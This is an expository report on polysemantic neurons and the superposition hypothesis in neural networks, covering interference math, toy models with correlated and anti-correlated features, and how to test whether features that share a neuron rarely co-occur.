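# Polysemantic neurons and rarely co-occurring features as evidence of superposition

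## What polysemantic neurons are and how superposition explains them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. A much-discussed example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described this neuron using a method that starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds strongly. An extra term pushes the resulting images apart so that they cover the range of things the neuron responds to. The images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also rejected the idea that the neuron detects something cats and cars have in common, because the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets but no subtler shared trait.

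A polysemantic neuron can respond to both cats and the fronts of cars, two things that rarely appear in the same photograph. That may be a coincidence, since most pairs of things seldom share a photograph. It may also be why the two can share a neuron, because the neuron seldom has to represent both at once. The superposition hypothesis, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, favours the second explanation. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons, and that sharing neurons does little harm as long as the features involved rarely occur together.

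Polysemantic neurons make it harder to work out what a network computes by reading its weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

### Neurons, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers. In a typical layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for a direct output of such a function, as this report does. A neuron's value on a particular input is its activation. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, its state is the point (3, 1)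 in a plane. The state of a layer with a thousand neurons is a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car" or "is the phrase social security". Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues use the second definition.

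Most work on the subject assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Feature *i* has a direction W_i and a strength x_i on each input, and the state of the layer is the sum

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "contains a dog" as the direction (1, 0) and "contains a car" as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features, while the second is monosemantic because it responds only to the car. InceptionV1 also has monosemantic neurons. Some in its early layers respond to curved edges at one orientation. Olah and colleagues supported this interpretation by testing the neurons on synthetic curves, rotating the images, and rebuilding the detector with hand-set weights.

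A direction need not line up with any one neuron, and in some layers there is no reason to expect it to. For example, a language model represents words as vectors called word embeddings. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next layer's weights changes what every coordinate represents without changing the model's behavior.

A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back restores (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore special directions, which researchers call a privileged basis. Features that each have their own neuron can pass through the ReLU without disturbing one another, which favors aligning features with neurons during training. Consistent with this,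 *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations of neurons often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

This incentive makes polysemantic neurons puzzling. A word embedding has no privileged basis, so mixed meanings along its coordinates would not be surprising. If neurons are polysemantic in a layer that does have a privileged basis, something must outweigh the advantage of keeping features apart.

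### Superposition and interference

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap, yet each feature can still be read back. This is feasible in high-dimensional spaces because, although a space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*.

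The overlap has a cost. A simple way for a later layer to read feature *i* is to take the dot product of the state h with the direction W_i. If all directions have length 1, the result is

W_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j

The first term is the value we want to read. The second is interference, the error that other features add to this feature's readout. Interference is zero if the directions are at right angles or if the other features are absent.

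Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. The layer has no ReLU of its own, so its two coordinates can be negative. The dot product between any two different directions is −1/2. When one feature is present at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU on the readouts sets the negative ones to zero, so the feature is recovered exactly even though three features share two dimensions. When two features are present at strength 1, each of their readouts is 1/2, half the true value. When all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the layer's state is the same as for an input with none of them, so no later computation can distinguish the two inputs.

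So the nonlinearity can remove the interference when only one feature is present, and in this example interference does damage only when features appear together. If features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, they rarely appear together, and Elhage and colleagues argue that the gain from representing extra features can then exceed the loss from interference.

Thresholds can also let a layer of neurons detect a single feature from polysemantic neurons in the layer before. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in the next layer can add their activations and fire only when the sum is high. A car wheel activates both neurons and brings the sum above the threshold, while a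 cat ear alone activates only the first and leaves the sum below it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion of superposition to early studies of embeddings, vectors that stand for words or other inputs, by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of "tie", whose vector combines several components. The most important of these lie close to words for clothing and words for competition records. The word rarely has both senses in the same sentence.

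### What the pigeonhole argument leaves open

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, then by the pigeonhole principle some neuron must help represent at least two of them. With 80 features and 20 neurons, at least one neuron must help represent four or more. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses this argument, and Elhage and colleagues call polysemanticity "inevitable" once features outnumber neurons.

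The argument depends on the premise that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is plausible for real networks but has little direct support. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of people's names. The language model GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and it probably stores information about more people than that. It also has to respond to many compound words, phrases and facts. Nobody has listed these features one by one, so this is an estimate of what the model must be able to distinguish. It is a strong estimate because there is no obvious limit to the number of rare but useful patterns in internet text.

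Even granting the premise, the number of features and neurons does not determine *which* features share a neuron. For example, if two neurons must each hold two of four features (cat face, cat legs, car front, car wheel), there are three ways to pair the features. One puts both cat features on one neuron and both car features on the other. The other two put one cat feature and one car feature on each neuron. All three satisfy the pigeonhole principle, but features that share a neuron often appear in the same picture in the first arrangement and seldom do in the other two. Any claim that rarely co-occurring features end up together therefore needs a further premise about how much harm interference does and how training responds to it.

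The InceptionV1 neuron is a mixed case by this standard. Car fronts seldom appear with cat faces or cat legs, but cat faces and cat legs very often appear together. This counts against the prediction only if the two cat responses are separate features rather than parts of one.

Elhage and colleagues leave open whether different networks would group the same features on a neuron. If the groupings were random, comparing networks would reveal which neurons are polysemantic. In their own small networks, however, they found that correlations between features strongly influenced the grouping, so the groupings need not be random.

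### The 2020 statement of the prediction

*Zoom In* links neuron sharing to co-occurrence in a passage about how InceptionV1 handles cars. The layer mixed4c, in the second half of the network, has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer doesn't keep a neuron of this sort but spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, dogs in particular. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. They wrote that a later layer can still retrieve the dog feature accurately "as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur".

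They drew a second conclusion from the order of events. The network first had a neuron for cars alone, and only in the next layer mixed the car feature with others. If cars and dogs were hard to disentangle, the neurons would have been mixed from the start, so they called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". The evidence shows that difficulty in telling cars from dogs did not force the mixing, but it shows less about why the car feature was mixed with dog features in particular. ImageNet includes more than a hundred kinds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many dog neurons, and a car feature spread over the next layer at random would land on many of them too.

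The passage also gives only a condition, that sharing works *if* the two features stay apart. The prediction that features on the same neuron will seldom co-occur needs a further assumption, that training tends to find the arrangements in which sharing does the least harm. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical arrangement of this kind in a language model, in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other parts of the network have already identified the type of text, and the network uses this to interpret each neuron. The 100 neurons can then represent 200 features, and the scheme fails only on text that is both Python code and a romance novel.

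### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is a proposed explanation of it, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons by the pigeonhole argument, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as both Shi and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, stress.

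Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Consider a layer in which two neurons carry one feature each, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron carry both features. The directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the readout of the other, and rotating back recovers both. Two dimensions are enough for two features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than by neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each direction overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. The rotated pair fails the first condition. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, one must also count the features that the decoder recovers.

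Studying a single neuron can establish that it is polysemantic. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, and Gurnee and colleagues note that demonstrating it conclusively would require identifying more features than there are neurons. Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes, even in a layer with a privileged basis. In particular, two features may land on the same neuron by chance at the start of training and stay there, even though the layer has neurons to spare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

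Measuring how often features co-occur can help identify the cause of polysemanticity without a full list of features. If features share a neuron because this avoids interference, they should appear together in inputs less often than they would if they were independent. If they share a neuron by accident, there is no obvious reason to expect this. The questions are whether trained networks show this pattern and, where they do, whether causes other than superposition would also produce it.

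## Why superposition predicts that shared features rarely occur together

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied it with their toy model, a small network trained to compress a list of feature strengths and then rebuild it. In this case, the error in the rebuilt list can be calculated by hand and is proportional to how often the two features appear together.

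### Two features in one dimension

Call the features A and B and their strengths a and b. A strength is zero when the feature is absent and lies between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network stores both in a single number h, using the weights W = [1, −1]:

h = a − b

The two features point in opposite directions, and Elhage and colleagues call such a pair antipodal. To rebuild the strengths, the network multiplies h by the same weights and applies a ReLU. In matrix notation the output is ReLU(WᵀWx), where x is the list (a, b). It consists of two estimates:

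estimate of a = ReLU(a − b)

estimate of b = ReLU(b − a)

If only A is present, the first estimate is a and the second is ReLU(−a), which is zero. Both are exactly right, and the same holds when only B is present. If A is present at strength 0.8 and B at 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.5 and 0. Each is too low by 0.3, so the total squared error is 0.18. In general, both estimates are too low by the smaller of the two strengths, so the total squared error is 2·min(a, b)².

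To find the average error, suppose that each feature is present on a fraction p of inputs and that both are present on a fraction q. Suppose also that the strengths of present features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average of min(a, b)² is then 1/6, so

expected loss from sharing = q × 2 × 1/6 = q/3

The network could instead give the whole dimension to A, with W = [1, 0], and always report B as absent. That costs b² whenever B is present. The average of b² is 1/3, so

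expected loss from dropping B = p/3

Neither calculation includes a bias, a constant that the network could add before the ReLU. If the features are independent, q equals p², so at p = 0.01 sharing adds a hundredth as much loss as dropping B.

Because q cannot exceed p, sharing is never worse than dropping B when the two features matter equally. The condition is stricter when B matters less. If errors on B count only a tenth as much as errors on A, sharing is better only when B is present on fewer than about 18% of the inputs that contain A. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where every present feature has strength 1, so the two features cancel completely when both are present. Sharing then gives a loss of 2q, and dropping one feature gives a loss of p. For independent features, sharing is better only if p is below one half.

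These results depend on the ReLU. Without it, the model would estimate B as −a when A occurred alone, and the expected loss from these weights would be 2p/3 whatever the value of q. Sharing would then be worse than dropping a feature, however rarely A and B occurred together.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is present and the network must detect that the other is absent. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and their contributions add or cancel. In the antipodal pair, the ReLU removes all the alternating interference, so the remaining loss of q/3 comes entirely from simultaneous interference.

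Alternating interference is usually easier to remove, even when two directions overlap positively. Suppose the dot product of the two directions is 0.3 and both features have strength 1 when present. The readout of A is 0 with neither feature, 0.3 with B alone, 1 with A alone and 1.3 with both. Subtracting 0.3 before the ReLU removes the false signal from B, and a larger weight can restore the reading of A. The case with both features is harder because the network must produce the same output for 1 and 1.3. This requires a function that rises and then levels off, but ReLU and GELU, a smoother function common in language models, keep rising.

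Alternating and simultaneous interference also differ in how often they occur. If two independent features are each present with probability p = 0.01, exactly one is present with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and both with probability 0.0001. At p = 0.001, these probabilities are about 0.002 and 0.000001. The frequency of alternating interference is therefore roughly proportional to p, as is the benefit of representing a feature, while the frequency of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Gurnee and colleagues infer that the harm from simultaneous interference mainly determines whether a network uses superposition.

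With many features, some will often be present together even if any given pair rarely is. Among 100 independent features, each present with probability p = 0.01, two or more are present on about 26% of inputs. If the features form 50 antipodal pairs, with each pair at right angles to the rest, both features of at least one pair are present on only about 0.5% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often formed small groups of this kind, with overlap only inside each group. They note that this makes several features less likely to interfere at once.

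Suppose a feature with p = 0.01 has three possible partners of the same frequency. A mutually exclusive partner gives q = 0, an independent one gives q = 0.0001, and one that accompanies the feature half the time gives q = 0.005. By the same arithmetic, the last causes 50 times as much interference as the independent partner, but replacing the independent partner with a mutually exclusive one reduces interference very little. Gurnee and colleagues similarly call simultaneous interference "a non-issue" for sufficiently rare and uncorrelated features. A network in superposition therefore benefits greatly from avoiding partners that often appear together, but only slightly from choosing partners that never do.

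### A neuron that fires for both features

An antipodal pair is a poor model of the neuron that responds to cats and cars. In the pair, h is positive for A and negative for B, but a neuron with a ReLU cannot have a negative activation. If the neuron computed ReLU(a − b), it would not fire for B. A neuron that fires for both features has positive weights on both, so its activation is something like a + b. An activation of 0.6 could then come from A alone at 0.6, B alone at 0.6, or both at 0.3.

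*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) classes this sort of positive overlap as harmful interference, since a false signal in the positive direction can corrupt the reconstruction of a feature. A ReLU on the output cannot remove the false signal in this case, because it is as large as a true one.

The prediction reverses when a neuron represents the two features on its own. The best linear estimate of each feature is then half the activation, (a + b)/2. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected loss is p/3 − q/4, which falls as the features occur together more often, because the sum of two features that usually appear together is a reasonable guide to both.

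This arrangement can also be better when h can be negative. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, gave an exact solution for the two-feature case without a bias. He found that when features are common and both are important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, instead of opposite. With the fixed weights used here, equal weights give a lower loss than [1, −1] when B is present in more than four-sevenths of the inputs that contain A. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap that helps reconstruction in this way constructive interference, and shows that correlated features can produce it in larger networks.

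If a neuron represents two features that rarely occur together, something else in the network must determine which one is present. In Gurnee and colleagues' example of Python code and romance novels, the type of text does this. Elhage and colleagues found a different solution in a network trained to output the absolute value of each input. One neuron stored two features at strengths 2 and 1/2, and the output layer read them back with weights 1/2 and 2. When the strongly stored feature was present at strength 1, its own reading was correct, but the other feature's reading was 4 instead of 0. A second neuron cancelled this false reading by inhibiting the other feature's output. This inhibition is harmless when the other feature is absent, but it can suppress that feature when both are present.

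A network can also identify a feature by the set of neurons that respond to it. In a model with ten features and five ReLU neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that very sparse features each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Suppose a later layer reads each feature by adding its two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. This recovers a single feature at strength 1 exactly. If two features that share a neuron appear together, the total squared error is 5, partly because the shared neuron's doubled activation makes other features seem present. If the two features share no neuron, the error is 4, because four other pairs of neurons are now fully active. With n neurons and every pair in use, the error is n for features that share a neuron and 4 for features that don't. Under this readout, sharing a neuron between features that often occur together does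 more harm in a larger layer, but features on entirely different neurons also interfere.

These examples support the prediction for neurons, though less directly than the antipodal pair does. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish storing features that a network has already computed from using neurons to compute new ones. Most of the theory concerns storage, and they write that superposition among neurons is less well understood because the nonlinearity adds its own interference.

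### When sharing capacity lowers the loss

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget that the network divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum includes i itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2. A feature that the network does not represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

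When the loss is as low as possible, a little extra capacity must reduce it equally for every partly represented feature, because otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss further. A feature that would still benefit more than this at full capacity gets a dimension to itself, and one that would benefit less even at zero capacity gets none. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each increase in capacity reduced the loss more than the last, the network would do best to give some features a whole dimension and ignore the rest.

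Scherlis and colleagues solved a case with neurons that square their inputs. The network must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², with fewer neurons than features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. k is the fourth moment, the average of x_i⁴. For variables scaled in this way, it equals the kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. A larger k gives poor representation more weight relative to interference.

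Sharing lowers the loss only when k exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Sparsity raises k because a feature that is rarely present must take larger values when it is present to keep a variance of 1. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are then uniform around zero, k is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01, k is 180, and features share capacity if their importance lies between a threshold and about a ninetieth of that threshold. The threshold depends on the number of dimensions and the importance of all the features. Features above this range get their own dimensions, and those below it are not represented. Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern in numerical experiments that replaced squaring with ReLU and GELU.

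This result explains why rare features of middling importance should share dimensions. Because it assumes independence, it cannot determine which of them should share with which. Relaxing the assumption shows where co-occurrence would enter. In the derivation, the interference between features i and j carries a weight equal to the average of x_i²x_j², which is 1 for independent features. If their presence is correlated but their signs remain random, the weight becomes

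P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j))

The co-occurrence ratio, which statisticians call lift, is 1 for independent features, less than 1 for anti-correlated features and 0 for mutually exclusive ones. A pair with a ratio of 10 contributes ten times as much interference as an independent pair with the same overlap. Correlation also changes another part of the loss, so finding the best arrangement would require a new calculation.

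The toy models differ in how many other features each feature shares capacity with. In the squaring model, all the features that share capacity form one large group and spread over many neurons. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features formed small groups, often pairs. If a trained network resembles the squaring model, each pair of features on a neuron accounts for only a small part of the total interference, so any effect of co-occurrence on a given pair should be weak.

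### Three versions of the prediction

The claim that shared features rarely occur together can mean that each feature is rare on its own. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls rare features natural candidates for superposition.

The claim that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together is nearly empty as a claim about co-occurrence, because almost any two rare features seldom occur together, whether or not they share a neuron. Two independent features that each appear on one input in a thousand appear together on one input in a million. Even with a co-occurrence ratio of 100, they would appear together on only one input in 10,000, and someone who looked through a thousand inputs would probably never see both at once. The claim does imply that common features should more often have neurons to themselves, but that can be tested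 without counting joint occurrences.

A stronger version of the prediction is that features on the same neuron occur together less often than they would if they were independent, giving a co-occurrence ratio below 1. This accounts for how frequent each feature is, but independence is a poor model of real data. Suppose a text collection is divided equally among ten topics, and each feature is confined to one topic and independent of the others within it. Two features chosen at random have a one in ten chance of belonging to the same topic. Their ratio is 10 if they do and 0 if they don't. The average ratio is therefore 1, but nine pairs in ten never occur together. Even if the network assigned features to neurons at random, most pairs that shared a neuron would never occur together.

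Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they test whether two genetic alterations tend to occur together. If some tumors carry far more alterations than others, unrelated alterations will occur together more often than a simple independence calculation predicts. Canisius, Martens and Wessels (2016), in *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer*, concluded that biology drives mutual exclusivity but that chance explains most co-occurrence. Inputs to a neural network can vary in the same way, since a crowded photograph contains more features than one of an empty sky.

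The version of the claim that bears on superposition is that features on the same neuron co-occur less than equally frequent features that do not share a neuron. In the ten-topic example, if features were assigned to neurons at random, nine pairs in ten would be mutually exclusive in both groups. A network that avoided interference would put fewer same-topic pairs on the same neuron. The comparison also accounts for features that exclude one another by definition, such as two different phrases ending at the same word, because their ratio is 0 whether or not they share a neuron.

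### How much data the comparison needs

Showing that two rare features occur together less often than chance takes a lot of data. Suppose A and B each occur at one token in a thousand, where a token is a word or part of a word. If they are independent, they should occur together once in a million tokens on average. The probability of seeing no joint occurrences in a million tokens is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so a count of zero is hardly evidence against independence. In ten million tokens, the expected number is ten, and the probability of seeing none falls to about 0.00005.

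If an event has not happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If A and B never occur together in a million tokens, the upper limit on their joint probability is three in a million. This is a co-occurrence ratio of 3, so they could still occur together three times as often as independence implies. With ten million tokens, the limit on the ratio is 0.3. If each feature occurred at one token in 10,000, it would take 300 million tokens without a joint occurrence to bring the limit down to 1.

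A departure from independence is harder to detect when two features occur together at half the expected rate than when they never do. If A and B are as common as before and independent, the expected number of joint occurrences in 20 million tokens is 20. A test that rejects independence at 12 or fewer joint occurrences would do so wrongly with a probability of about 0.04, and would detect a true rate of half the expected one with a probability of about 0.79.

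These figures treat every token as an independent trial. But words recur within a document, so joint occurrences cluster and the tokens provide less information than their number suggests. Resampling whole documents instead of single tokens would give a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty. Pooling many pairs helps with rare features, since a thousand pairs with an expected count of 1 each have a combined expected count of 1,000. But the total can hide large differences between pairs. In the ten-topic example, a tenth of the pairs account for all the joint occurrences.

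### What a fair test must report

Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions in 2022. A test based on co-occurrence would need to report at least the following:

- How the researchers defined the features, and whether they did so before seeing which neurons respond to them. Anyone who picks out polysemantic neurons by eye is looking for *unrelated* features, which already favors features that seldom meet, and may count two features that always appear together as one.
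- What counts as appearing together. Neurons in a language model act on one token at a time, and those in an image network such as InceptionV1 act on one region at a time. A cat and a car at opposite ends of a photograph need not interfere in the same activation.
- What counts as sharing a neuron, including how strongly each feature must affect it and whether both features raise its activation. The theory differs for features that push a neuron in opposite directions.
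- The frequency of each feature, the number of inputs, and the expected and observed joint counts, with an interval for the ratio even when the observed count is zero.
- The results for pairs that do not share a neuron, taken from the same layer and matched for frequency. Matching for topic as well would answer a narrower question, because keeping features from different topics on the same neuron is one way for a network to avoid interference.
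- The whole distribution of ratios in both groups. The loss penalizes frequent companions far more than independent ones, so the clearest sign of superposition would be a shortage of pairs with ratios well above 1 among those that share a neuron. An average or a count of mutually exclusive pairs could miss it.

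## Toy models with correlated and anti-correlated features

Calculating which arrangement of features has the lowest loss doesn't show that training reaches it, so Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in which they controlled which features appeared together. Prieto and colleagues later trained the same kind of network on word patterns from real text and found that features that often appear together can also share directions.

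### Correlated and anti-correlated sets

These networks compress n feature strengths into m numbers and rebuild them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a bias. In most of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues made the features independent, each with a strength of 0 with probability S and otherwise between 0 and 1. To vary how often features occurred together, they grouped them into sets.

In a correlated set, one random draw determines whether all the features are present or all are absent, but their strengths vary independently. Fur, ears and eyes in photographs of animals would behave roughly like this. In an anti-correlated set, the draw determines whether any feature is present, and if so, exactly one is chosen at random. Different sets are independent of each other.

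Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a set is active. The co-occurrence ratio is 1/p for two features in the same correlated set (20 at p = 0.05), 0 for two features in the same anti-correlated set, and 1 for features in different sets. The experiments therefore cover only features that always appear together, never appear together, or are independent.

### Four and six features in a plane

Most of these networks had two hidden dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues could plot each feature's direction as a point in a plane. They trained several networks on two sets of two features. When the features in each set were correlated, they took directions at right angles, which left each feature opposite a member of the other set. When the features in each set were anti-correlated, they took opposite directions.

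Both results agree with the expected loss for an antipodal pair without a bias, which is a third of the probability that both features are present. If correlated features were opposite each other, the total loss for the two pairs would be 2p/3, or about 0.033 at p = 0.05, which is no better than dropping one feature from each pair. Placing features from different sets opposite each other reduces the loss to 2p²/3, or about 0.0017.

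The arrangement affects the loss much less for anti-correlated sets. The loss is zero when mutually exclusive features are placed opposite each other, and p²/6, or about 0.0004, when features from different sets are. Training found the better arrangement in these tiny networks, but such a small gain might have little influence in a network with thousands of features.

A toy model with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions cannot keep every feature at right angles to the other feature in its pair. The six feature directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features do not form a hexagon.

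The difference comes from how false readings combine. Neighboring features in a regular hexagon have directions 60 degrees apart, so an independent feature that appeared alone would cause a false reading on both of its neighbors. But each neighbor of a correlated pair is 60 degrees from one member and 120 degrees from the other, so the two false readings cancel when the pair appears at equal strengths.

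If the strengths a and b differ, the cancellation is incomplete. With no bias and a squared length of 2/3 for each direction, the two readouts are (2a + b)/3 and (a + 2b)/3, and one feature outside the pair receives a false reading of |a − b|/3. For example, strengths of 1 and 0.5 produce readouts of about 0.83 and 0.67. The stronger feature still has the larger readout, but the gap between the readouts is only a third of the true difference.

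Two correlated features can also merge into a single direction. The network then stores only their principal component, (a + b)/√2, the combination that varies most. It discards the difference between a and b, and the expected loss is p/12 per pair, a quarter of the loss from dropping one feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that the three pairs merged one after another as the features became more common. All six features stayed separate when p was below about 0.05. One pair merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution was close to that of principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In some other runs, a pair merged even though a better arrangement existed, which Elhage and colleagues attribute to a failure of optimization.

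"Toy Models of Superposition" summarizes these results as an "order of preferences". Correlated features take orthogonal directions if there are enough dimensions, lie side by side if there aren't, and merge into their principal component if there are fewer still. Anti-correlated features tend to share a dimension, ideally in opposite directions. So even in these first experiments, features that always appear together could share a direction if the network had too few dimensions.

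### Larger sets

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. The features in each set were nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between sets. The layer held twice as many features as dimensions, but an input that activated only one set caused very little interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks behave this way, researchers could treat the features active on a narrow range of inputs as if they were not in superposition. They add that this would not be enough for claims about a model's behavior on all inputs.

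In another network, which represented two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, the arrangement of features changed during training. The network first learned a linear solution like that of PCA and only later separated the features. It usually ended with the six directions at the corners of an octahedron, where each feature was opposite a member of the other set.

Correlations can also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in toy classifiers with six classes and two dimensions, the geometric similarity between training runs rose from 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs to 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs.

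These experiments show that co-occurrence can determine which features share a dimension. They are weaker evidence about large networks. Elhage and colleagues are much less confident that the geometry will generalize than that superposition will. They also left open whether anti-correlation would let a network store more features.

### Features taken from real text

Relations between real features are more complicated than always or never being active together. "December" often appears near "Christmas" but also appears without it, and both are related to dozens of other words. Prieto and colleagues built a toy problem with such relations and called it bag-of-words superposition.

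The researchers took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words and prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training examples is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. It doesn't record their order or how often they appear. The features are the words, so the researchers knew every feature and could count how often features occurred together.

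Prieto and colleagues trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on these lists and split its estimate of each feature into parts:

estimate of x_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference. If features are sparse and only weakly correlated, the interference is mostly noise. The network then needs a squared length ‖W_i‖² close to 1 to preserve the signal, and a negative bias with a ReLU to remove small false readings.

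Interference can instead contribute to the correct output. Suppose two words always appear together and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When they are present, the signal for each word is 1/2 and the interference from the other is also 1/2, so both readouts are 1. When they are absent, both readouts are 0, so the network does not need a ReLU to correct the readouts in either case.

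PCA extends this to many features. If the features vary around their averages along at most m directions, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct them exactly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i, the part of x_i missing from the signal. Real text meets this condition only approximately, and the leftover variation causes errors, some of which a bias and a ReLU can remove.

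### Why small weights favor constructive interference

The two ways of handling interference differ in the sum of their squared weights. If each of d features needs a squared length of about 1, the sum is about d. A PCA solution with m dimensions has a sum of exactly m. For two words that always appear together, the sum with PCA is 1 instead of 2. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, it would be 800, compared with 10,000 if every word had a direction of length 1.

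Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore favors constructive interference. A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, has the same effect because it increases the difference between d and m. The argument compares two idealized solutions, and Prieto and colleagues say they do not have a complete mathematical account of when each one dominates.

They demonstrated the effect of the bottleneck with twelve artificial features representing the months. The program picks a point on a circle and makes the months near it likely to be present. With its default settings, neighboring months have a co-occurrence ratio of about 2, and months on opposite sides of the circle have a ratio of about 0.04.

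With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the twelve directions in a circle, as PCA does, so months that often appeared together had similar directions. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs of anti-correlated months instead. With twelve, every month had its own dimension. The data were the same throughout, so the number of hidden dimensions alone determined whether months that often appeared together had overlapping directions. However, the features were far from sparse. Each was present on about a third of the inputs, which is in the range where all of Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs merged.

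### What happened with real words

On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions clustered related words, such as sports terms. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, and two other mapping methods gave similar clusters.

Words can cluster even when the network reconstructs them poorly. Prieto and colleagues measured recovery with R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a guess that always equals the average. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. For these words, the network recorded the general subject of the passage but did not reliably record which words were in it, much as the merged pairs in the earlier experiments recorded only a sum.

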